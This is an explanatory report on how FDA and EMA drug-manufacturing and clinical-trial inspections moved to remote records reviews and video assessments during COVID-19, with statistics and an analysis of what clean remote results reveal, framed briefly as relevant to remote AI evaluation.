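# Remote Inspection of Drug Makers During COVID-19: What It Caught, What It Missed, and What It Suggests for AI Oversight

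## How drug inspections work and why they stopped in 2020

Drug regulators send inspectors to the factories and laboratories where companies make medicines, and to the clinics where they test them on people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this in the United States. In the European Union, national medicines authorities do it, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates them. These on-site inspections have long been the main way to find out whether a manufacturer follows the rules.

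The COVID-19 pandemic stopped most of these visits in March 2020. Regulators kept up some oversight remotely by demanding records and viewing plants over live video. This was a large practical test of an old question about how much a regulator can learn from a remote check that finds nothing wrong, compared with a visit that finds nothing wrong. The question now matters for artificial intelligence as well, because outside evaluators of an AI model often work remotely too, sending it inputs through a software interface and reading its outputs.

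### What the rules demand

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of legally binding standards for how companies make and test medicines and document their production. It covers raw materials, equipment, operating procedures, staff training, laboratories and the investigation of problems. US officials call it CGMP, with a C for "current". Equipment that was top of the line ten or twenty years ago may fall short today, according to the FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*. US law treats drugs made in breach of these rules as "adulterated", even though the drugs themselves may be fine.

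Regulators also test drugs directly. In product sampling, a laboratory analyses the finished product without examining how it was made. But testing destroys the tablets, so a manufacturer may test 100 from a batch of 2 million, in the FDA's example. If one tablet in a thousand is bad, the batch holds 2,000 bad tablets, and a random sample of 100 will miss all of them about nine times in ten. GMP therefore requires controls at each step of the process, and inspectors examine the process as well as the product. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency, told Congress in *Drug Safety* (Denigan-Macauley, 2021) that sampling cannot fully replace an inspection because it does not confirm that a plant keeps to quality standards.

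An outbreak that the FDA began investigating in December 2022, after the pandemic pause, shows the harm that contaminated drugs can cause. Contaminated eye drops had given patients antibiotic-resistant infections, which led to vision loss and deaths. When FDA inspectors went into the plant, they found, among other failings, that staff had not followed the procedures for keeping microbes out.

Clinical trials have their own standard, good clinical practice (GCP), which protects participants and keeps the data reliable. GCP inspectors check whether participants gave proper consent, whether the doctors followed the trial's written plan, and whether the results sent to the regulator match the patients' records. The FDA inspects the investigators who run trials, the companies that sponsor them and the ethics boards that approve them.

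### Three reasons for a visit

GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), the fullest public account of FDA inspections in these years, divides visits to drug plants into three types.

The FDA conducts a preapproval inspection before allowing a new brand-name or generic drug onto the market. Inspectors check that the data in the company's application are accurate and authentic, and that the plant can make the drug as described. The FDA can skip this inspection if the plant recently passed one for a similar or more complex product.

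Surveillance inspections are routine inspections of plants whose drugs are already on sale. They cover systems that may serve many products. The FDA does not inspect every plant every year. In fiscal 2019, it had about 4,200 establishments in its catalogue and carried out about 1,700 inspections of all types, so it uses a risk model to rank plants and inspects the highest-risk ones first.

A for-cause inspection follows a specific warning, such as a patient's complaint, a report from the manufacturer itself, or an earlier enforcement action that needs follow-up. Because inspectors already have reason to suspect a problem, they find serious deficiencies more often than in routine inspections.

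### What an inspector does on site

Under the FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2026), the inspector reads the plant's file of past inspection reports, complaints and recalls before visiting. Once there, the inspector walks through the plant as early as possible to see how materials move, where contamination might get in, how employees behave, and where the plant keeps its manufacturing records. These observations shape the rest of the inspection. The inspector also checks areas where problems tend to turn up, such as those for quarantined product, returned goods and reworked batches.

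Inspectors then review records, watch operations and question staff. Pitts (2023), in *Understanding CGMP Inspections and 483s*, a talk by an FDA drug-inspection expert, lists six systems that a GMP inspection draws on: quality, facilities and equipment, materials, production, packaging and labelling, and laboratory control. For preapproval visits, under the FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), inspectors watch the processing lines and laboratory methods and compare them with the written description in the application. They choose key or random data sets and trace the summary figures back to notebooks and instrument files. They may also question key staff, such as the engineer who led the work to show that the process gives consistent results.

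Every preapproval inspection includes a data integrity audit, for which the FDA distinguishes factual integrity from contextual integrity. Information has factual integrity if it is original and matches what the company submitted. For example, the trace from the laboratory instrument gives the same purity figure as the application. Contextual integrity concerns everything around that figure, such as whether the same instrument run also included samples that failed, and whether the stock of ingredients fits the number of batches the company says it made. A firm can submit a genuine test result and still mislead by leaving out the failures before and after it.

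Inspectors also do cruder checks, such as looking for backdated tests, correction fluid, and results from one batch passed off as another's. They can hold an original document up to the light to see what is under the correction fluid, which they can't do with a scan. If the operation seems beyond the firm's abilities, they check whether the plant made the batches itself or a subcontracted "shadow factory" made them without the FDA's knowledge.

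By law, if a company delays, denies, limits or refuses an inspection, the FDA may deem its drugs adulterated for that reason alone and can ask a court for a warrant.

In-person visits have weaknesses too, and these were worst abroad. Before the pandemic, almost all inspections inside the United States were unannounced. Foreign plants generally got about 12 weeks' notice when inspectors flew in from the United States, which gave them time to fix problems or hide them. In fiscal 2018, US-based inspectors took part in 90% of inspections in India and 73% of those in China. Denigan-Macauley also pointed out that inspectors generally relied on the plant to provide translation, sometimes by one of its own employees, and that they had little room to extend a visit because they made foreign inspections back to back on three-week trips. How remote checks compare with visits therefore depends on the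 kind of visit.

### What follows an inspection

If inspectors see conditions that they think may break the law, they list them on a Form 483 and give it to the plant's management at the end of the visit. The form is not the agency's final verdict, and the company generally has 15 business days to respond.

The FDA then weighs the form, the full inspection report and the company's answer, and puts the inspection as a whole into one of three classes:

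- **No action indicated**: the inspectors found no deficiencies, or only insignificant ones.
- **Voluntary action indicated**: they found deficiencies, but the FDA leaves the company to correct them.
- **Official action indicated (OAI)**: the deficiencies are serious enough to warrant regulatory action.

The first two count as acceptable compliance, and more than 90% of inspections result in one of them, according to the FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance*. After an OAI classification, the FDA may hold back approval of any pending drug application that names the plant, and it will generally lift the classification only after verifying the repairs on site. It may also publish a warning letter describing the violations and the enforcement that may follow if the company does not correct them. For a foreign plant, the heavier sanction is often an import alert, which lets border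 staff detain the firm's products. In the worst cases, the government goes to court to seize drugs, shut a plant or prosecute.

European inspectors grade each deficiency separately. A critical deficiency has produced, or creates a significant risk of producing, a medicine that could harm patients. A major deficiency is less severe but is still a serious departure from GMP, or may lead to a product that differs from what the regulator authorised. Several smaller deficiencies can together count as a major one. The rest are minor, officially called "other". If the plant passes, the national authority issues a GMP certificate and enters it in a shared European database. Regulators normally rely on the certificate for up to three years after the inspection.

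### The stop and the slow return

In March 2020 the FDA postponed nearly all inspections, citing the safety of its staff. It postponed foreign inspections early in the month and domestic ones about a week later, continuing only those it judged, case by case, to be "mission critical". The number of foreign drug inspections fell from 84 in February to one in April. Between the March announcement and the end of September, the FDA carried out three, in Canada, Germany and India, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the previous two years.

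In July 2020 the FDA announced that it would restart domestic inspections county by county according to local infection rates, but in early December only 49 of the more than 3,000 US counties met the conditions for routine surveillance inspections. FDA staff stationed in China began some preapproval inspections there in October 2020, and staff in India did the same in January 2021. According to GAO, the FDA resumed normal domestic operations in July 2021 and began returning to normal foreign operations in March 2022.

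GAO's yearly totals show how far inspections fell. The US fiscal year runs from October to September, so fiscal 2020 includes five months of normal inspections.

| Fiscal year | Domestic | Foreign | Of the foreign: India and China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 694 | 977 | 472 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 376 | 374 | 185 | 750 |
| 2021 | 306 | 59 | 34 | 365 |
| 2022 | 487 | 276 | 100 | 763 |
| 2023 | 444 | 621 | 302 | 1,065 |

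The FDA nearly stopped inspecting foreign plants in fiscal 2021. It carried out nine inspections that year in India, which had nearly 600 plants subject to inspection. The 2023 total was still 36% below the 2019 total, long after the travel bans had ended, because the agency was short of inspectors. Inspector vacancies rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024, and the FDA had hired about 63% of its current inspectors within the previous five years.

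The mix of inspections changed along with their number. During the pause, the FDA prioritized for-cause inspections and certain preapproval inspections, and in fiscal 2021 it made more for-cause than surveillance visits. Any comparison of results from before and during the pandemic, such as how often inspectors found serious violations, has to account for this change.

The FDA failed to complete more than 1,000 of the surveillance inspections it had planned for fiscal 2020. Missed inspections affect later years because FDA policy requires the agency to prioritize any plant that it has never inspected or has not inspected in five years. Those two groups made up 30% of the priority list for fiscal 2020. Denigan-Macauley estimated that they could make up 73% of the list for fiscal 2022 if postponements continued, which would displace plants that the risk model ranked as most dangerous. The FDA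 later planned shorter inspections for some low-risk plants to reduce the backlog. In fiscal 2024, the share of planned inspections going to higher-risk plants rose for the first time since the pandemic began, although the backlog was still affecting which plants the agency chose.

### How much a clean result is worth

Regulators filled some of that gap with remote checks. The value of those checks depends mostly on whether their clean results can be trusted. When a remote check uncovers falsified records, the regulator can act on them, and it matters little that nobody travelled. A clean result is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the plant is sound or that the check missed something.

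Suppose that 10 of 100 plants have a serious problem and that no check ever raises a false alarm. If a visit catches 8 of the 10, 92 plants get a clean result, and 2 of those (about 2%) have a serious problem. If a remote check catches only 4, 96 plants get a clean result, and 6 of those (about 6%) have a serious problem. More generally, if *p* is the share of plants with a serious problem and *s* is the share of those problems that a check catches, the chance that a clean result hides a problem is *p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *ps*). If *s* is zero, this equals *p*, so the regulator has learned nothing from the check.

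The whole comparison therefore depends on the values of *s* for remote work and for visits. These values may also differ by type of violation, since a dirty filling line and a forged test record may not be equally easy to see through a camera. Ordinary inspection statistics cannot provide these values, because a plant is recorded as clean when every check misses its violations.

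## The FDA's remote regulatory assessments

The FDA made up for some of its missed visits with two remote tools, which it calls remote regulatory assessments (RRAs). In a records request, the agency demands documents from a plant and reviews them in its own offices. In a remote interactive evaluation, FDA staff watch the plant over live video, question its employees and view its data by screen sharing. Companies must answer a records request but can decline a video session, which strongly affected what the FDA could do with each tool.

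Neither tool is legally an inspection. An inspection generally means FDA officers physically enter the premises, according to the FDA's main guidance on the subject, *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025). The FDA therefore issues no notice of inspection when a remote assessment starts and no Form 483 when it ends.

### Records requests

Congress created this power in 2012, when it added section 704(a)(4) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets the FDA demand, before an inspection or instead of one, any records or other information it could examine during an inspection. The agency rarely used the power before the pandemic. GAO gives the example of 10 plants, in countries such as Colombia, Egypt and Pakistan, that the FDA would not routinely inspect because of travel warnings.

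The FDA requests records on Form FDA 4003. By law, it must describe the records it wants and explain why it is asking. It may ask for the records of particular batches, test results, complaints, equipment records, written procedures, and the studies showing that a process gives consistent results. It may also ask for lists, such as every batch the plant made and what became of it, or every discrepancy the plant investigated. A reviewer with a full list of batches can notice a failed one that the other documents leave out, although the company also compiles the list and could omit the batch there too.

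The FDA can ask for read-only access to a company's electronic databases, ask employees to walk its staff through the data, or ask the company to run searches and send the results. Read-only access gives the company less control over what reviewers see, because they can look for things that nobody mentioned. When the company runs the searches, reviewers have to trust that it ran them properly and sent everything it found.

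The FDA may give a company 15 calendar days to respond, or 30 if it wants the records translated. It can set a shorter deadline when, for example, a decision on a drug application is due. Companies scan paper records where possible and send the files through a secure channel that the FDA chooses. Early in the pandemic, some had to split their records across several emails because of size limits, until the agency expanded its use of a file-sharing platform. A translation should come with confirmation that it is complete and accurate, the translator's name and qualifications and, where appropriate, a copy of the original.

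A dishonest company could use those two weeks to alter or recreate documents, and the reviewer would see only a scan of the result. But companies abroad could also tamper with documents before an in-person visit, because the FDA usually announced those visits well in advance.

Until mid-2021, the FDA did not routinely tell companies what it had found in their records. It now usually ends a remote assessment by giving the company a written list of observations, meaning conditions or practices that its staff think may break the law, and encourages the company to respond within 15 business days. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that this closely resembles the Form 483 procedure. The FDA does not issue a list when it wanted the records only to prepare for a visit, or when they show that the plant makes no drugs for the US market.

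The FDA can base a warning letter or an import alert directly on what it finds remotely. But if it inspects the plant afterwards, its inspectors must confirm a remote observation on site before they put it on a Form 483. The FDA also generally makes its usual follow-up visit after taking regulatory action based on a remote assessment.

Refusing a records request can break the law. The FDA has warned that it may treat a failure to cooperate as limiting an inspection, and so deem the plant's drugs adulterated. The agency has issued warning letters and import alerts to companies that ignored its requests or answered them inadequately. OFW Law's *Examining FDA's New Alternative Tools for Drug Pre-Approval and Pre-License Inspections* adds that if the plant is part of a pending drug application, refusal can delay the decision or lead the FDA to send back the application with a list of unresolved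 deficiencies.

### Remote interactive evaluations

The FDA introduced its video sessions in April 2021, 13 months after it stopped most visits. By then, regulators in other countries were already inspecting plants by video, as industry associations had told GAO. In January 2021, GAO had recommended that the FDA consider whether it needed more such tools, according to *FDA Drug Manufacturing Oversight During Covid-19* by Giaquinto, Auchincloss and Schnedar.

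The FDA's *Remote Interactive Evaluations of Drug Manufacturing and Bioresearch Monitoring Facilities* (2021) sets out the procedure for live remote sessions. The agency chooses the plants, and companies cannot apply. For a drug awaiting approval, the FDA would propose a session only if live contact would help it assess risks it had found in the application and it saw no data integrity problem or other issue that called for an inspection. It set similar conditions for clinical trial sites. The FDA meant to exclude plants it already suspected of falsifying records, so the sessions offer little evidence on whether video can expose falsification.

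The FDA first writes or calls to ask whether the plant is willing and able to take part. If the plant agrees, the two sides hold a short planning meeting about the scope, the timetable, translation and what the FDA expects to see on the video tour. They also test the internet signal throughout the building. The FDA usually requests records before the live session so that it can use that time efficiently.

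The FDA hosts the session on its own Microsoft Teams, Zoom or Adobe Connect account, usually during the plant's working hours. The plant has to supply the cameras, because the agency cannot lend or accept equipment. Reviewers may want to watch workers handle sterile products, clean and set up machines, weigh materials, take samples or run laboratory tests. They can accept recorded video of some of this work, but for a new biological medicine (one generally derived from living material) they usually expect to see the manufacturing steps live. They arrange interviews through the plant's contact person and examine documents on a shared screen.

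If the video quality is too poor or the session does not show enough, the FDA can end the session and inspect the plant instead. Otherwise it holds a closing meeting, usually presents a written list of observations, and later sends the plant a report. The agency generally does not record the video, but it may ask for copies of records its staff saw on screen.

Ropes & Gray note that the FDA has to announce any remote assessment in advance. The plant therefore knows the date, the purpose and much of the video tour's route before it starts. An inspector on site can at least walk into a room that was not on the schedule, whereas a reviewer on video has to ask someone to go there.

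### What a company can refuse

The FDA needs a company's consent before a video session and tells the company that it may decline. The company can also withdraw partway through. The FDA will not take enforcement action solely because a company declined, but it may respond with an inspection of the plant, which the company cannot refuse. It also warns that a decision on a drug application may take longer without the session.

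According to GAO, the FDA can take regulatory action if a company refuses to let an on-site inspector photograph a piece of equipment, but not if the company refuses a reviewer's request to point the camera at the same equipment during a video tour. A company could therefore agree to a session, show its best rooms and stop when the questions became awkward. The FDA could then only threaten to inspect in person, which was a weak threat while it was hardly inspecting abroad.

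The same rule made records requests clumsier. During a visit, an inspector who doesn't understand a document can ask the person who wrote it. But FDA officials told GAO that adding a live conversation to a records request would turn the mandatory request into a voluntary remote interactive evaluation. One investigator said that colleagues hesitated to call because the company could then decline to take part. Most exchanges took place by email instead, sometimes over several rounds.

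In its budget requests for fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025, the FDA asked for the power to require live evaluations. In its final guidance of June 2025, the agency states that these evaluations are voluntary, even for plants subject to records requests. It also says there that it intends to keep communication open about records it has received, but this does not oblige a company to join a call. The FDA still lacked the power to require live evaluations in September 2025, almost a year after GAO's report, and again called them voluntary.

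Congress did change two other things through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022. It extended mandatory records requests to medical device makers and clinical trial sites. Section 704(a)(4) had not previously covered trial sites. The act also allowed the FDA to rely on records, where appropriate, to meet requirements for both preapproval and surveillance inspections. Early in the pandemic, the agency had told GAO that only its own in-person inspections and the reports of European regulators could meet its legal requirements for surveillance. The FDA now has more legal freedom to skip a visit than it had during the emergency, but it does not plan to use that freedom for routine surveillance.

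### How often the FDA used each tool

In fiscal 2021, the FDA made only 365 inspections but did nearly 600 records reviews to gather information it would normally have collected during an inspection. The reviews were split almost evenly between American and foreign plants. The FDA did fewer reviews as inspections resumed, and in fiscal 2022 and 2023 more than two-thirds of the reviews were of foreign plants, most often in China and India.

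The FDA also sent more narrowly targeted requests, which stayed fairly common after visits resumed. Between fiscal 2021 and 2023, it sent more than 500 to plants that had never had a surveillance inspection for human drugs, to find out whether they needed one. In more than 200 cases the plant did not, for example because it was not making drugs for the US market. Remote checks suit this task well because the question is simple and a wasted trip is expensive. The agency also requested records from about 50 other plants to prepare for planned visits, and sent hundreds of requests about possible contamination of hand sanitiser and of liquid medicines such as cough syrup.

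Over the same three years, the FDA held nine remote interactive evaluations of drug plants, all of them abroad. Each concerned an application to market a drug or a request for emergency authorisation, so the company wanted a favourable decision and had a reason to cooperate. These evaluations are too few and too unusual to show how well video would work if a company were hiding problems.

In July 2022, AuntMinnie's *FDA releases guidelines on remote assessments* reported a larger FDA total of more than 1,470 remote assessments in the United States and more than 600 abroad, but that total was not limited to drugs. According to Ropes & Gray, as of July 2025 the FDA published no data on remote assessments comparable to its inspection databases, despite requests to do so. Outsiders therefore could not tell how often remote assessments found violations, or which kinds.

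Remote reviews helped keep drug approvals moving. The FDA received more than 13,500 applications for medical products between March 2020 and March 2021, and judged that about 600 of them needed some inspection work before it could decide. Giaquinto and colleagues report that only 48 drug products were delayed solely because the agency could not carry out a GMP inspection. This is good evidence that the FDA could keep making decisions without visiting, but it doesn't show that the decisions were right, since a review that missed a serious problem would also have kept an application on schedule.

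The agency also used remote information to reassess the risk at plants awaiting routine inspections. As a result, some plants on its fiscal 2020 surveillance list were not on the fiscal 2021 list. A remote check that misses a violation may therefore also postpone the visit that would have found it.

#### Reports from foreign regulators

GAO counts a third practice among the FDA's "alternative tools". The FDA often reads an inspection report from a trusted foreign regulator instead of sending its own staff. This is easy to confuse with remote assessment, but someone has still visited the plant. Success with these reports is therefore not evidence of what the FDA can find using a camera or scanned records.

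Mutual recognition agreements let the FDA substitute reports from regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland for its own inspections. For plants in those regulators' own countries, it did so about 100 times in fiscal 2019, more than 160 in fiscal 2020 and almost 200 in fiscal 2023. It also accepted European reports on plants elsewhere, such as in India and China, about 30 times in fiscal 2021 but fewer than five times in fiscal 2023, because European inspectors had been travelling less too. Reports from other regulators can only supplement the FDA's own information, and their quality varies. One was three pages long and had too little detail for the FDA to use.

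### From emergency measure to standing policy

The FDA intended its 2021 guidance on video sessions to last only as long as the public health emergency, but over the next four years it made remote assessment a permanent part of its oversight. The guidance documents describe the agency's approach and do not bind companies, whose duties come from the statute.

| Date | Step | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
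| April 2021 | Guidance on remote interactive evaluations | Set up voluntary video sessions during the emergency |
| July 2022 | First draft guidance on RRAs | Described mandatory and voluntary assessments for use after the pandemic |
| December 2022 | Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act | Widened the power to request records and the use of what they show |
| September 2023 | Draft guidance on plants in pending applications | Proposed remote tools as a normal part of application review |
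| October 2023 | New draft guidance on remote interactive evaluations | Replaced the emergency version |
| January 2024 | Revised draft guidance on RRAs | Took in the 2022 law and clarified what the FDA would tell companies |
| June 2025 | Final guidance on RRAs | Settled the general procedure |
| September 2025 | Final guidance on plants in pending applications | Settled when remote tools can support or replace a preapproval inspection |

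The revisions dealt mostly with procedure, and none gave reviewers control of the camera. In the January 2024 draft, the FDA said it would describe the records it wanted, explain why it wanted them, and tell companies when an assessment was over. When it published the final version in June 2025, the FDA listed further changes, including a clearer distinction between mandatory and voluntary requests, clearer steps for obtaining consent, and more detail on live access to company data.

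The FDA's *Alternative Tools* (2025), guidance published that September, covers plants that make drugs awaiting approval. The agency agreed to issue guidance on keeping the pandemic tools during negotiations with industry over renewing the fees that help fund its reviews. The FDA will consider a remote assessment when, for example, the plant has already had inspections covering similar operations, the tools can adequately address the risk at hand, patients urgently need the drug, or travel is impossible. If a plant is already subject to certain FDA actions over earlier violations, the agency will generally wait for a follow-up visit to confirm that the violations have been corrected before it uses remote tools there.

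The September guidance also covers inspections in which inspectors visit the plant while an FDA specialist joins by video. The specialist can take part only with the company's permission. But because inspectors are on site, the FDA keeps its ordinary inspection powers, and the specialist does not depend entirely on the company for a view of the plant.

Under a May 2025 executive order on domestic drug manufacturing, the FDA intends to give priority to plants in the United States when it uses these tools for applications. Remote assessment began mainly as a substitute for travel, but this policy directs it first to the plants that are easiest to visit. Also in May 2025, the agency announced plans for more unannounced inspections abroad.

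### Present use

The FDA has returned to doing routine surveillance on site. FDA officials told GAO that they do not plan to regularly replace surveillance inspections with records reviews unless travel becomes difficult again. They do plan to keep requesting records to decide whether a plant needs a visit, to look into possible violations and to support decisions on drug applications. They also planned to request records before some foreign surveillance inspections in fiscal 2025, so that inspectors could concentrate on critical concerns. They were considering wider use of video sessions in application reviews when the plant has a good compliance history.

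Doing more assessments remotely would save the FDA little beyond travel. A remote assessment that covers the same areas as an inspection takes about as long and largely occupies the same inspectors. Officials said they would rather spend that time at the plant, because remote tools do not allow a full assessment of how it makes its drugs. Since fiscal 2024, staff at the FDA's drug review centre have led the remote assessments for applications, which frees some of the inspectors' time for surveillance and for-cause visits.

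The agency is also trying to save time with shorter visits. In April 2026 it began a pilot of one-day inspections at lower-risk sites, covering food, biological products, medical products and clinical research. Inspectors can stay longer if they find something significant. The FDA (2026) reported about 46 of these visits by late April, most of which ended in "no action indicated", and planned to continue the pilot through fiscal 2026. One would expect mostly clean results at sites chosen partly for their low risk. The agency said it would track how long the visits last, how often inspectors extend them and how useful the findings are. To learn what a one-day visit misses, it would also have to do full inspections at some of the same sites.

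## The EMA's distant assessments

European inspectors used much the same tools as the FDA during the pandemic, including scanned documents, shared screens and live video, but their remote assessments had a different legal effect. If a European authority was satisfied with what it saw remotely, it could issue a GMP certificate, the same document it issues after a visit.

### Who inspects, and what counts as a distant assessment

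The EMA can ask national authorities for an inspection before a medicine is approved, or afterwards, for example as a routine re-inspection or because of a suspected quality defect. National authorities also run their own inspection programmes. A working group of senior inspectors from all of these authorities meets at the EMA and writes their common guidance.

In 2020 the working group adopted two temporary measures, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2022). It allowed distant assessments, and it automatically extended the validity of existing GMP certificates without any new check. Authorities kept extending certificates until the end of 2024, so a plant that inspectors last visited in 2018 could still have had a valid certificate six years later. For some plants, the realistic alternative to a distant assessment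 was therefore to have an old certificate extended.

The current rules are in the EMA's *Guidance related to GMP/GDP and PMF distant assessments* (2024). (GDP is good distribution practice, the equivalent standard for wholesalers. A PMF, or plasma master file, describes the blood plasma used in a company's medicines.) In a distant assessment, officials assess a site's compliance "on the basis of documents and interviews" without visiting the site, using technology to communicate, view systems and share information.

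This definition does not include video of the plant, so an authority could in principle assess a site through documents and calls alone. Two distant assessments may therefore rest on quite different evidence.

### How an assessment works

The authority first decides whether a remote check suits the site, considering how critical the manufacturing and the products are. Priority for on-site inspection goes to sites that no European inspector or treaty partner has visited and to sites with complex processes, such as sterile manufacturing.

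The authority then contacts the site early to find out whether an assessment is feasible. The site needs a secure way to send large files and hold live discussions. It must also share the screens of its computer systems or give inspectors read-only access to them. The two sides consider time zones and whether the inspectors need a translator. If staff and inspectors are many hours apart, their schedules should still overlap for part of each day so they can talk.

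The site normally hosts the communication platform, but a European inspectorate can consider hosting if the site cannot. The FDA hosts its own sessions. The EMA's example of a good set-up has separate virtual rooms, so that several inspectors can question different employees at once. It also has smart glasses or mobile cameras connected to the call. Smart glasses show the inspectors roughly what the employee wearing them sees. Fixed cameras, drones and recorded video are also acceptable.

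The site gets the same notice as it would for a visit. Inspectors draw up a plan and share the relevant parts with the site so that the right employees are available. They may also ask for documents in advance. After an opening meeting by video or telephone, they review records, interview staff and, if the site has suitable cameras, look at its operations and equipment.

The EMA suggests having site drawings and process diagrams at hand to help inspectors stay oriented. An inspector can also use the drawings to notice that the camera has passed a door without going through it, but someone at the plant still has to turn back and open it.

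At the end of each day, inspectors may tell the site which documents they plan to review the next day so that staff can scan them. They may also announce when they move to a new topic, such as deviations from procedure. Advance notice speeds up the work but gives a dishonest company a night to alter the records. An inspector on site can instead ask for a logbook and watch someone take it off the shelf.

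The assessment ends with a closing meeting and a report in the same format as an ordinary inspection report. The report must state that the inspectors worked remotely, and whether and how they assessed physical aspects of the plant. The process can take longer than an equivalent visit.

The EMA has separate rules for new blood and plasma centres whose parent company already runs other centres listed in a plasma master file. Inspectors rely on interviews, documents and presentations by the centre's staff. They need read-only access to any electronic data systems, and the centre must provide photographs of rooms and equipment if necessary. Nobody may record the session. The report must state that the inspectors did not assess the physical facility, and they tell the centre at the closing meeting that it will need a visit when circumstances permit.

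#### Hybrid inspections

If inspectors can make a short trip, they can review documents remotely and use their time on site for the manufacturing areas, facilities and equipment. The EMA treats the two parts as one inspection with a single report and outcome. The certificate records an on-site inspection, with a remark that part of the work was remote. This approach lets inspectors see the plant for themselves, but they may still have to rely on scans for much of the paperwork.

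Regulators have also run an international pilot in which one authority leads the inspection on site while others take part remotely. Cell & Gene (2026) reported that the participating regulators had extended their pilots through 2026.

### What follows a good or bad result

If the result is positive, the national authority should issue a GMP certificate that lists the inspection type as "Distant Assessment", so anyone who looks it up can see that no inspector went to the plant. The certificate does not show whether the inspectors toured the plant by video or only read its documents; that detail belongs in the report.

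The authority should also consider an on-site inspection once circumstances permit, and may schedule it earlier than it would have after a visit.

If inspectors find a critical deficiency at a new site, the application that depends on it goes on hold until they can inspect the site in person. At other sites, the authority follows its usual procedure for serious violations and can issue a statement of non-compliance based on remote evidence alone.

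Some distant assessments cannot confirm compliance because of the limits of the method. In May 2020 the EMA waived its fee for a later visit in such cases, as Mezher (2020) reported in *EMA waives certain GMP inspection fees during COVID-19*.

These rules most strongly guarantee a visit to sites where the remote check has already found a serious problem. A new site with a critical deficiency cannot go ahead until inspectors arrive, while a new site with a clean result can get its certificate straight away and be visited once travel resumes. But any violations that the cameras and documents missed are at the sites with clean results. The later visit is the protection against those violations, and its value depends on how soon the authority makes it.

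### From crisis measure to limited routine use

The first version of the guidance, from October 2020, was for emergencies. *EMA Distant Assessment Guidance*, a trade summary from the time, quotes it as not intended to replace on-site inspections "outside of crisis situations". Authorities were to follow up with an on-site inspection when circumstances allowed, and to consider short visits within Europe if travel and health rules permitted.

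Version 4, of June 2024, allows distant assessments even when inspectors can travel, provided that the site's activities are limited and it has a good compliance history. The EMA gives three examples:

- an importer that handles only the paperwork and never the medicines;
- a quality control laboratory that performs only a few methods of analysis;
- a check that a company has made the corrections it promised.

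In each case, most of what inspectors need to see is in documents or a small part of the site. Distant assessment of complex plants, such as those that make sterile or biotechnology products, remains a last resort for crises in which no other supervision is possible.

Version 4 also advises against using distant assessments for two inspections in a row. The EMA does not explain this advice, but there is a good statistical reason for it. In the earlier example of a remote check that catches 4 in 10 serious problems, about 6% of clean results miss one. If a second remote check has an independent 40% chance of catching each of those, the share falls to about 4%. But if the first check missed them because they were out of the camera's view or absent from the documents, the second will probably miss them too, and the share stays at about 6%. A visit is more useful at that point because the problems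 it misses can differ from those a remote check misses.

European regulators have since made remote assessment a more permanent part of their oversight. The EMA's procedure for verifying plants outside the EU includes distant assessments for when travel is not possible. In January 2025, new guidance from PIC/S, an international network of inspectorates, took effect. GMP Publishing's *PIC/S* reports that the guidance covers fully interactive assessments, partially interactive ones, desktop reviews and hybrid inspections, and that PIC/S expects remote methods to remain in use after the pandemic. PIC/S sorts remote assessments by the level of live interaction, a useful distinction that the EU certificate does not make.

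The working group now plans to promote hybrid inspection, distant assessment and reliance on other regulators' work as ways to verify GMP compliance. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026), which runs to the end of 2028, includes these methods in a wider effort to target inspections better and increase inspectors' capacity.

The European Commission's proposed reform of medicines law would also make remote inspections easier for inspectorates, according to *GMP Update*. The Council adopted the new rules in October 2026 and final approval followed by early December, according to the trade-site article *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*. Lawmakers may have changed the proposal's wording on remote inspections before final approval.

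### Clinical trials

The EMA treated clinical trials more cautiously. Its guidance on remote GCP inspections, dated May 2020 and published in June, ruled out remote inspection of investigator sites, the clinics and hospitals where doctors treat the participants. According to *EMA issues guidance on remote GCP inspections* (Mezher, 2020), this was because clinic staff were already under strain from the pandemic and national laws on patient data could prevent inspectors from seeing the original medical records remotely.

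That removed one of the most important GCP checks, the comparison of a trial's reported results with patients' own records. Inspectors could still remotely inspect the companies that sponsor trials and the contractors that run them, but they needed access to the trial's electronic files, the forms holding participants' data, and the audit trails that record changes to them. An audit trail can show that someone changed a blood pressure reading a month late, but not whether the original reading matched what a nurse wrote down.

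The EMA's 2020 guidance also warned that preparing for a remote inspection would be much more demanding than preparing for a visit. The inspection itself could also take longer, partly because inspectors might have to operate several systems at once. The inspection team and the EMA's committee for human medicines were to decide case by case whether a remote inspection was suitable.

EMA's *Guidance on Remote GCP Inspections During Public Health Threats, Political Conflicts* (2024) extended the approach to wars, natural disasters and other major disruptions. A more recent EMA draft on running trials in public health emergencies suggests partial solutions to the problem of patient data. A sponsor's own monitors could in some cases view medical records through controlled remote access, or by video without copying or recording them, if the site could support this and protect the data. This proposal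 does not settle what government inspectors may see.

### How often authorities used them

The EMA's figures for GCP inspections cover only those that its committee for human medicines requested. Inspectors carried out 34 in 2020, including seven remote and three hybrid inspections (*EMA publishes 2020 / 2021 GCP Annual Reports*). In 2021 they carried out 27, including three fully remote and three hybrid inspections, according to the EMA's *Annual Report of the Good Clinical Practice (GCP) Inspectors Working Group (IWG)* (2022). About three-quarters of the inspections over the two years were ordinary on-site visits, although some of the 2020 visits may have taken place before travel stopped.

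Routine GCP inspections had stopped. All 27 inspections in 2021 had a specific trigger, and 11 were at investigator sites. The committee had requested one of the inspections in October 2019, but it did not take place until 2021 because inspectors could not travel and judged that a remote inspection was not feasible. The restriction on investigator sites affects a large part of the programme in normal times as well, since these sites accounted for 42 of 67 GCP inspections in 2024, according to EMA's *Annual Report of the Good Clinical Practice (GCP) Inspectors' Working Group (IWG)* (2025).

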